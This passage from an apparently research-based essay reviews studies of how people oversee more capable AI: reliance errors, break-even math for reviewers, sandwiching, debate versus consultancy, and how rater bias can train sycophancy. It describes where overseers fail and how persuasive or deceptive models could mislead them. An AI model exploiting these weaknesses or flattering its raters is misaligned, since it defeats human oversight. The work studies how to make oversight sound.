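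Even people who usually chose well were easy to mislead. Among those who had invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many may have simply picked the lower percentage fee, which was the right choice for large investments. An overseer who knows an answer is right but not why might be just as easy to mislead.

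### When a sceptic is the better overseer

People who distrust AI may be better at catching its errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task similar to an overseer's. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and scored only the answers for the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

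A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. People favourable to AI and automation let more errors through, and participants who had not taken the survey performed much like them. A company that hires graders without asking about their attitudes may therefore get mostly people who trust AI.

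The sceptics' advantage depended partly on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose a sceptic rejects 80% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, while a more trusting overseer rejects 60% and 10%. With Beck and colleagues' mix of four wrong figures and three right ones, the sceptic would judge 76% of answers correctly and the trusting overseer 73%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the sceptic would judge 71% correctly and the trusting overseer 87%. At that accuracy, the sceptic would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Accepting a wrong answer may do that much harm in safety work, so a company could reasonably prefer a distrustful overseer even for an accurate model.

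Beck and colleagues could not randomly assign attitudes, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways. The pattern remained, however, after they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Scepticism also cannot replace knowledge, since participants caught 82% of figures with mistakes such as swapped digits but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

The randomised parts of the experiment suggest that effort also causes over-reliance. People who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. Marcoccia and colleagues' payments may have worked better because every answer counted, regardless of rank. To avoid discouraging rejections, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the answers and another correct them.

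### When each error appears

Four conditions may help explain why people sometimes give AI too little weight and sometimes too much. Researchers have tested some of them by changing one condition within an experiment. The evidence for the others comes only from comparing studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

| Condition | Under-reliance seems likelier when | Over-reliance seems likelier when | Evidence |
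|---|---|---|---|
| Own first answer | The person already has a confident answer | The AI's answer comes first | Experiments for over-reliance; comparison of studies for under-reliance |
| Importance of the skill | The person takes pride in it | The person cares little about it | Comparison of studies only |
| Feedback | A good AI is seen to make mistakes | A poor AI's mistakes stay hidden | Experiments for both |
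| Knowledge of the AI's accuracy | No clear pattern | A poor AI's accuracy is unknown | Experiment for over-reliance only |

*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Almog's workers, who always answered first, often kept their own answers when a more accurate AI disagreed. Participants in the studies by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues did not have to answer first, and they mostly followed the AI when it was wrong.

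People can still trust AI too much after giving their own answer first. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked students to answer 30 science and reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the model argued against an answer that the student was unsure of. It persuaded 61% of students even after feedback had shown that it was wrong four times in a row. As in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, people who were less confident in their first answer were generally easier to persuade.

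In another experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues randomly varied whether students received feedback. The model answered the first four questions correctly for some students and incorrectly for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer the student had felt very sure about. Among students who talked with the model and received feedback, it persuaded 67% of those it had helped and 21% of those it had misled. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Students therefore needed to learn the correct answers before they could tell a reliable model from an unreliable one.

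But feedback can also cause under-reliance. Dietvorst and colleagues' randomised experiments showed that people lose confidence in a good model after seeing it err. Jones and colleagues' helpful model had made no errors before the final question. A real overseer will see a good model make some mistakes, so she needs to compare its record with her own, not only notice its failures.

Telling people how accurate an AI is can keep them from relying too much on a poor one. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed which one was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers told only some participants how accurate it was.

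Participants who did not know that the worst AI was right only 20% of the time became less accurate than they had been alone. Telling them its accuracy prevented this. The best AI improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew how good it was. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that people had expected the weaker systems to be better than they were. Telling people how accurate a good AI is may do less to correct under-reliance, since the workers in Almog's study and the participants in Zonca and colleagues' study had this information and still favoured their own judgments.

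Under Tesser's model, people who take pride in a skill should be less willing to accept help with it. This fits a loose comparison in which Huang and colleagues' physicians discounted an AI tool while other people accepted wrong answers about films. But the physicians' training, habits and responsibility for patients could also explain the difference. None of these experiments varied how much people cared about a skill and then measured which AI answers they accepted, so the condition most closely tied to ego threat is the least tested.

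### Whether threat can cause over-trust

Threat might lead people to trust AI too much in two ways. They might exaggerate the ability of an AI that outperforms them, as in the genius effect, or they might decide that their own judgment no longer matters and stop trying to check. Exaggerating the AI's ability would mainly raise an overseer's override threshold, while giving up would probably also lower her sensitivity.

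No experiment discussed here has shown either effect in people overseeing AI. In Asbach's poker experiment, losing to the AI lowered people's trust in its competence. Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure threat, and they leave open whether people stopped saying "I don't know" because they trusted the AI, because having an answer made committing seem less risky, or because the AI's fluency kept them from noticing their uncertainty.

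Ordinary trust in AI explains much of the evidence, with no need to assume that people feel defeated. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. When Jones and colleagues gave students no feedback, the students did not tend to defer more as the conversations went on, so they did not need to lose to the model repeatedly before deferring to it. They could still have believed before the study that they were no match for AI.

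People may be giving up even if their confidence rises. A chemist may be sure of an answer because the model gave it, yet have lost confidence in her own ability. Researchers would need to ask separately about people's confidence in the answer and in their own ability. They would also need to record whether people who receive discouraging feedback on an unrelated skill spend less time checking and accept more wrong answers.

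### When a person ought to defer

Philosophers disagree about how a person should treat the judgment of someone more reliable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this dispute to AI. According to preemptionism, which Zagzebski and others have defended for human authorities, a person should replace her own reasons with the authority's verdict. The main argument is that if a model has a better track record than she does, mixing her judgment with its verdict risks making her less accurate than adopting the verdict outright. According to the total-evidence view, she should give the model's verdict great weight but keep her own reasons too.

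Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is right 90% of the time, the chemist is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%

On both views, she should adopt the model's answer, but a preemptionist would be 90% confident in it and a supporter of the total-evidence view 79%. The two views lead to different answers only when she has unusually good evidence. If she is right 95% of the time when her evidence is this strong, the chance that the model is right falls to 32%. On the total-evidence view, she should then keep her own answer, while a preemptionist would still switch.

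Lange objects that preemptionism is especially risky with AI. Users may assume that a successful system already accounts for everything they know. The system may also give no sign of uncertainty when it is wrong. And a user who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict no longer understands why she believes the answer. A preemptionist can reply that people are bad at judging when their evidence is good enough, since most of Almog's workers would have done at least as well by copying the AI.

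Lange proposes that people defer to a reliable AI unless one of four conditions holds: the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, the AI shows signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the person has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. The last condition is the easiest to abuse, because an overconfident person can nearly always think of something the AI might have missed. They could guard against this by writing down the missing evidence before rejecting the answer.

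The philosophical dispute is about what a person should believe, but an overseer also has to report what she found. If the chemist repeats the model's answer, her employer gets no independent check. She can believe the model is probably right and still report that her own calculation gave a different result. Her employer could therefore ask for her assessment before she sees the model's answer, and for her final judgment afterwards.

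## Checking the answers of a more capable model

An employer might ask the chemist for a final judgment on each of the model's answers. Whether acting on her judgments makes the results more accurate depends on how often the model is right, how many of its errors she catches and how many of its right answers she overturns. For questions with two options, a short calculation shows when review starts to help.

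### The break-even condition

Suppose a model is right with probability *p*. The overseer overrides its wrong answers at a rate *c* and its right answers at a rate *r*, counting all its answers and not only those she initially disagrees with. (Here *c* stands for "catches", not for the measure of readiness to reject in signal detection theory.) With two options, overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one, and overriding a right answer always gives the wrong one. So:

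accuracy after review = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

Without review, accuracy would be *p*. Review gains (1 − *p*)*c* and loses *pr*, so it helps only if:

*r*/*c* < (1 − *p*)/*p*

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and an overseer overrides half of its wrong answers and a fifth of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, she corrects 50 of the 100 wrong ones and spoils 180 of the 900 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 77%. Her ratio of *r* to *c* is 0.4, and the condition allows at most 0.11. If she still corrected half the errors, she could override at most 5.6% of the right answers without lowering accuracy.

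The condition tightens quickly as models improve. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the ratio must be below about 0.01, so an overseer who catches half the errors can override only one right answer in 200. If she kept her old habits, she would reduce accuracy from 99% to about 80%. She would be no worse at her job than before, but accuracy would fall because there would be fewer errors for her to catch and more right answers for her to wrongly override.

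Review helps when more than half of the overrides are justified. In the first example, only 50 of 230 are. A company can estimate this share by sending a sample of overridden answers to a specialist, even if it doesn't know how accurate the model is.

Telling the overseer to override less would prevent most of the damage, but it would not make her useful. Her two rates imply a sensitivity of 0.84. Under standard signal detection theory, if she used the best threshold for checking a model that is right 90% of the time, she would override about 1.4% of wrong answers and 0.1% of right ones, raising accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. If threat only lowers an overseer's threshold, removing it would stop her from doing harm but leave her with almost nothing to add. She would need greater sensitivity to add more, which might come from expertise, time or better evidence.

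Questions with more than two options are harder still, because an overseer who correctly rejects an answer may replace it with another wrong one.

### When accepting a wrong answer does more harm

Many overseers approve or block an output instead of choosing between two answers. If the chemist approves a faulty procedure, someone could be hurt. If she blocks a sound one, the laboratory loses a day. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as blocking a right one. Review then helps if:

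*r*/*c* < *k*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The overseer's review in the example now does more good than harm if a wrong acceptance is more than 3.6 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. With the model that is right 99% of the time, a wrong acceptance would have to be about 40 times as harmful.

The table compares her with a second overseer who has the same sensitivity but an override threshold half a standard deviation lower, a shift that status threat might cause. The second overseer catches 69% of wrong answers and blocks 37% of right ones. Each figure in the table is the total harm from 1,000 answers by the model that is right 90% of the time, counting each blocked right answer as 1 unit of harm.

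| Harm of one wrong acceptance | No review | First overseer | Overseer quicker to reject | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 230 | 361 | 900 |
| 5 | 500 | 430 | 484 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 680 | 638 | 900 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 1,180 | 947 | 900 |

Once a wrong acceptance is about eight times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the overseer who is quicker to reject does less harm than the other. An overseer who rejects more answers than is best for accuracy may therefore be worth having where errors are dangerous. The company could get the same benefit by asking a calm overseer to be stricter, and it could adjust that instruction as the stakes changed. When a wrong acceptance is at least about 19 times as harmful, blocking every answer does less harm than relying on either overseer, and the company should not use the model for that task without a better check.

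Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a mathematical model where workers with limited time decide how much effort to put into each project they do with an AI. Workers who overrate the AI reduce their effort too much, so over some range a better AI lowers their total output. Workers who underrate it still benefit from a better AI, but more slowly. The model concerns productivity and has no overseer who accepts or rejects answers, but it gives another reason to worry more about overrating an AI than underrating it.

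To apply these formulas, a company must know the two override rates, which it can measure by giving reviewers answers already known to be right or wrong. *READY or Not* (2026), on how businesses deploy AI agents, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends planting known faults and comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. By its standard, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work, even if the results are accurate.

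Testing overseers with planted faults becomes more necessary as models improve, because a model that is right 99% of the time makes only ten errors in 1,000 answers, too few to show how good an overseer is at catching them. But planted faults may be easier to spot than the model's own mistakes, which tend to look plausible, so an overseer could score well on planted faults and still miss many real mistakes.

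### Two experiments on simple review methods

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which people checked answers from a model they knew was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which far stronger models have since replaced. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model, when asked directly, had answered exactly three correctly.

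Participants first gave their own answer and a probability that it was right. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked, usually about seven minutes per question. The instructions suggested ways to expose errors, such as asking about specific facts, or resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself. Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, which the researchers hoped would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Half also knew they could earn a £6 bonus, which depended on whether an AI that imitated their questioning became more accurate.

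Participants became more accurate after questioning the model, but their 71% accuracy was still below the model's 75%. The average probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect, perhaps because the bonus rewarded a useful style of questioning rather than right answers.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and participants ended with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, so *c* was 0.375. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. The ratio of that rate to *c* is 0.48, which is above the break-even value of 0.33 for a model that is right 75% of the time. With the same *c*, participants would have beaten the model if they had rejected fewer than 12.5% of its right answers.

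Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In another 12, the participant pressed the wrong button, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning. They would find fewer contradictions in the answers of a consistently wrong model, and might find none in those of a deceptive one.

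Reading arguments for both answers made no significant difference to overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more often right, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. Questioning the model also swayed these participants less in general, multiplying the odds they gave its answer by about three, compared with about five for the others. They did slightly worse on a score that penalises confident mistakes, probably because the others mostly sided confidently with a model that was usually right.

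### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and access to outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-option questions each over several weeks, for at least $17.50 a question. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, and GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and revised their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability.

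Half of the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. For the Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two words that might mean "cry". The list did not help, as participants who had it answered 73% of questions correctly and the others answered 74%. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The list made no detectable difference among the next 39, who earned an extra $15 for each right answer and could decide when to stop. Specialists thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have worked.

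Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them even when the answers were wrong, though confidence rose more when they were right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually comes with several true statements, and a person who verifies one of them may then trust the conclusion too. The questions could also be partly responsible, since searching for the answer to a question that misleads a model may return misleading results. Comparing people who did and did not see the wrong answers before researching the same questions would help separate these explanations.

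Seeing the model's answer first may have kept some participants from scoring higher. Ten additional people did the same research without any AI help and answered 73% of questions correctly, about the same as the 106 people in the main experiment. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not assign people to this group at random.

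An answer is more likely to be right when two independent verdicts agree on it. When two verdicts of about equal accuracy disagree and there is no other information, choosing between them is close to a coin toss, so having both doesn't improve overall accuracy. If the errors of the model and of the unaided researchers had been independent, the two would have agreed on about 62% of questions and been right on 89% of those. The company could then have sent the rest to a specialist. An overseer's agreement is much weaker evidence when she already knows the model's answer.

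### An earlier success with weaker models

These results were disappointing because an earlier experiment had raised hopes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a method called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The researcher picks a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, then asks ordinary people to get reliable answers out of the model. The researcher uses the experts' knowledge only to mark the results. The ordinary people stand in for future overseers of systems that no expert can check.

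Bowman and colleagues used an early Anthropic chatbot and two sets of four-option questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. People using the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone.

| Questions | People alone | Best result for the model alone | People with the model | Estimate for experts |
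|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| QuALITY | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

Only five people worked on each set of questions, and the researchers excluded the best performer on each because scores of 84% and 89% without the model were too high to represent people who need its help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which taught them how to question the model effectively. Overseers of a system that outperforms everyone would not have that feedback. Bowman and colleagues presented the result as showing that such experiments are possible, and warned that participants were sometimes very confident in wrong answers.

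Participants thought that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations, they found that participants sent more messages on exam questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5). In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

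By a rough calculation, this strategy could produce the whole gain. Suppose people know some answers for certain and guess among the four options on the rest. To score 57% alone, they would have to know 43% of the answers. If they gave those answers themselves and copied a model that was right on 66% of the remaining questions, they would score about 80%, more than the 75% that Bowman and colleagues observed. They could do this without judging whether the model's reasoning was sound.

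The gain from such a strategy is the share of answers people know multiplied by the model's error rate. It is about 15 percentage points in this example and would be 2 points with a model that was right 95% of the time. The gain with the better model would probably be even smaller than that, because better models tend to learn the things that many people know.

The evidence from the conversations is indirect, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers even if cross-examination helped. The pattern also did not appear in the story questions, where people may have contributed something else, such as checking the chatbot's quotations against the text. Still, Recchia and colleagues' own participants, who knew little about the subjects, failed to beat the model even with advice on how to cross-examine it.

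### Pairs in which the AI is stronger

Studies of other tasks show the same difficulty. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

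In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying bird photographs. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, overseers are less able to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones on tasks where it outperforms them.

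Newer AI has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or by 0.20 when unusual results were removed. Pairs did better when they divided the work, although the researchers did not test whether dividing it caused the improvement.

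One way to divide the work is to have people judge only the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's language model. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority verdict of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and people were right on 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

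The break-even condition explains why this can work. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences, so overriding it would improve accuracy only if the ratio of *r* to *c* was below 0.14. On the uncertain sentences, the limit rose to 0.65. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much. The benefit of the search results disappeared as people gained practice, so Jain and colleagues think that the best form of help has to change over time.

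The method fails if the AI's confidence does not indicate when it is likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a wider range of questions, including academic problems, long texts and the detection of deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 68.9%, the majority verdict of several laypeople scored 49.9%, and the best combination of the two scored 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Sending people only those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the model's confidence did not identify them. On the tests of deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

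Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where it was unsure. The participants' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, where it was wrong. Like the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments, they learned from the model without becoming much better at catching its mistakes. They were all laypeople, and specialists might have done better on the academic problems.

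None of these studies measured threat, and referring only uncertain cases to the overseer could raise or lower it. An overseer who sees only these cases may feel more useful. She may also conclude that the model is poor, as people did after watching an algorithm err in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. She may then reject too many of its answers when she later reviews its ordinary work.

### How a threatened overseer could distort training

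When a company trains a model on an overseer's judgments, her errors can affect answers she never sees. An overseer who feels threatened might reward answers that support her view of the subject, or mark down correct answers that contradict it. The effect of threat on training is an inference, because no experiment discussed here has varied threat and then trained a model on the resulting judgments.

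Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to affirm what a user believes at the expense of accuracy, supports part of this inference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically what happens when developers use such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts people's preferences. If the reward model gives higher scores on average to answers that endorse the user's belief, the main model drifts towards agreement. In the paper's computer experiments, such gaps in scores were common and caused drift in every set-up.

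A common formula for learning from paired choices, the Bradley–Terry model, shows how an overseer's pride might enter. It relates the chance that she prefers answer A to the difference between the two answers' scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a reviewer compares a correct answer with an incorrect one. Without bias, she would prefer the correct one 70% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.85 points between the answers' scores. Suppose also that pride adds 1 point to whichever answer agrees with her own first view, and that her first view is right on 70% of questions.

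| Her first view | Prefers the correct answer, without bias | Prefers the correct answer, with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Right (70% of questions) | 70% | 86% |
| Wrong (30% of questions) | 70% | 46% |
| All questions | 70% | 74% |

Her judgments become more accurate on average, so a company that tracked only her overall accuracy would see an improvement. But on questions she initially got wrong, she now prefers the incorrect answer more than half the time. Those are the questions on which a more capable model could correct her, and the training would push it to repeat her mistakes.

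The effect on the main model would be greatest if overseers shared a mistake, for example because most had learned the same outdated rule. The model could also learn to please them in ways that have little to do with chemistry, such as praising their reasoning or hiding a correction in the last paragraph. Developers would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary tact, because overseers might approve of both.

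An overseer who reacted to threat by giving up would distort training in the opposite direction. She would approve the model's confident mistakes along with its right answers, and training would make those mistakes more likely.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a correction that subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. The correction is for beliefs stated in the user's prompt, which usually doesn't include the overseer's own view. A company could learn her view by having her record an answer before seeing the model's, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends for reviewers in general. The company could then use questions with known answers to check how often she accepts a correct answer that contradicts her own, and give her judgments less weight where she rarely does.

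Such a check would reveal the bias but not its cause, since people's ordinary tendency to discount advice could produce it without any hurt pride. To isolate the effect of threat, researchers could again give some overseers discouraging feedback on an unrelated skill and train a separate reward model on each group's choices. If threat distorts training, the discouraged group's reward model should give lower scores than the other group's model does to correct answers that contradict what overseers commonly believe.

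## Judging a debate between two AI models

An overseer who checks a single answer has to find its flaws herself, and the experiments on simple review suggest that she often can't. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second AI model looks for the flaws, and the overseer judges which model has the better case. She no longer has to be as good at the task as the models are, but her verdict still depends on how much weight she gives to arguments from systems more capable than she is.

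### How debate works

Suppose a company wants to know whether a reaction will release a toxic gas at industrial scale. It tells one model to argue that the reaction will and an equally capable model to argue that it won't. Each writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. In later rounds, each model reads its opponent's case, attacks it and defends its own. A chemist reads the exchange, may ask questions, and picks an answer. If the company uses the debate for training, it rewards the model whose answer she picks.

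Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. If a model claims that no gas can form, its opponent can cite a measurement that shows otherwise. If such refutations usually persuade the judge, models will win more often by defending true claims, and training them to win should make them more honest. The assumption could fail if the arguments become too complex for the judge to follow, or if she can't check the facts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that a debater on the wrong side could invent a consistent story, so in their experiment, software marked which quotations were genuine.

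Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single model that argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would do no better than chance. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy to represent the worst outcome of ordinary training on human approval, in which a model learns to persuade people whether or not it is right.

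### How distrust changes a verdict

A short calculation shows what happens when a judge discounts what both models tell her. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. For the true answer:

judge's final log-odds = prior + *w* × net evidence

The prior is the judge's log-odds before the debate. The net evidence is how far both sides' arguments would move her towards the truth if she valued them correctly. The weight *w* is the fraction of that movement she actually makes. It resembles the weight of advice, but it applies to the strength of an argument rather than the distance between two estimates.

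Suppose the chemist leans towards the wrong answer, with a prior of −1, and the debate provides net evidence of +2. With a *w* of 1, she ends at +1 and assigns the true answer a 73% chance. With a *w* of 0.4, she ends at −0.2 and assigns it a 45% chance, so she picks the wrong answer. She needs a *w* above 0.5 to change her mind. The table shows the chance she assigns to the true answer from this and other starting points.

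| Chance given to the truth before the debate | Net evidence favours | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | Truth (+2) | 73% | 45% | 27% |
| 50% | Truth (+2) | 88% | 69% | 50% |
| 73% | Truth (+2) | 95% | 86% | 73% |
| 73% | Falsehood (−2) | 27% | 55% | 73% |

A judge who distrusts both debaters equally, which might seem fair, stays close to her first view. That does little harm if her first view was right, and it even protects her when the wrong side argues better, as in the last row. But companies would use debate mainly for questions where they can't rely on the judge's first view.

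Distrust matters less when the judge can check a claim herself, because she then relies on the evidence rather than the model's word. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which discusses experiments with AI judges, recommends finding out whether a judge uses a critique to verify something or merely takes it as testimony. A chemist who resents both models could still look up a boiling point one of them cites.

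### Experiments with neutral judges

The early experiments could hardly have detected this kind of distrust, because their judges had no prior opinion about the answers. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. Debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

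Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question with AI debaters and 21 trained human judges. The judges were right 60% of the time without help.

| Debaters or consultant | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers, which helps explain why debate had no advantage in the second row. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued alone for a wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did. Consultancy therefore becomes riskier as consultants become more skilled. Khan and colleagues found the same with AI judges, whose verdicts became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive but more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive.

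If the evidence favours the truth, a judge who starts at 50% will reach the right verdict with any *w* above 0. Discounting would lower only her confidence, from 88% to 69% in the table's example. Khan and colleagues found that judges were less confident after debates than their accuracy warranted. Michael and colleagues' judges were also underconfident after debates between people, but they were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure. These patterns fit a *w* below 1 for most verdicts, but ordinary caution about strangers' arguments would produce them too.

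Michael and colleagues also examined why judges reached wrong verdicts in debates between people. In 46% of these verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 33%, the judge had stopped the debate too soon. A judge who felt out of her depth might stop early to escape the task, but the scoring rule also gave judges a reason to stop by deducting points for every extra round.

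### When the judge has already taken a side

Overseers will often have an opinion before the debate starts, and one of the models will then argue that they are wrong. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone who has no leaning and doesn't know which answer the model under review prefers. A chemist who has told her manager that the reaction is safe is far from that ideal. If she sides with the model that disagrees with her, she also has to admit her mistake.

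This could make the chemist distrust one debater more than the other, which does more damage than distrusting both equally. Suppose the arguments for the truth are worth 5 in log-odds and the arguments against it 3, for the same net evidence of +2. She again starts at −1. If she gives both sides half their proper weight, she ends at 0, or 50% confidence in the truth. If she halves only the arguments that contradict her, she ends at −1 + 2.5 − 3 = −1.5, or 18%, so the debate has made her more confident in her mistake.

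Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges with strong views, 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Before each session, the judge recorded whether they thought a claim about the disease was true and how sure they were. Judges then heard from two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%.

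In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each person answered a question, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and answered again. The AI was Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, among the 80 who questioned a consultant.

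The published figures from both experiments allow a more revealing comparison, which separates judges who were wrong at first from those who were right.

| | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

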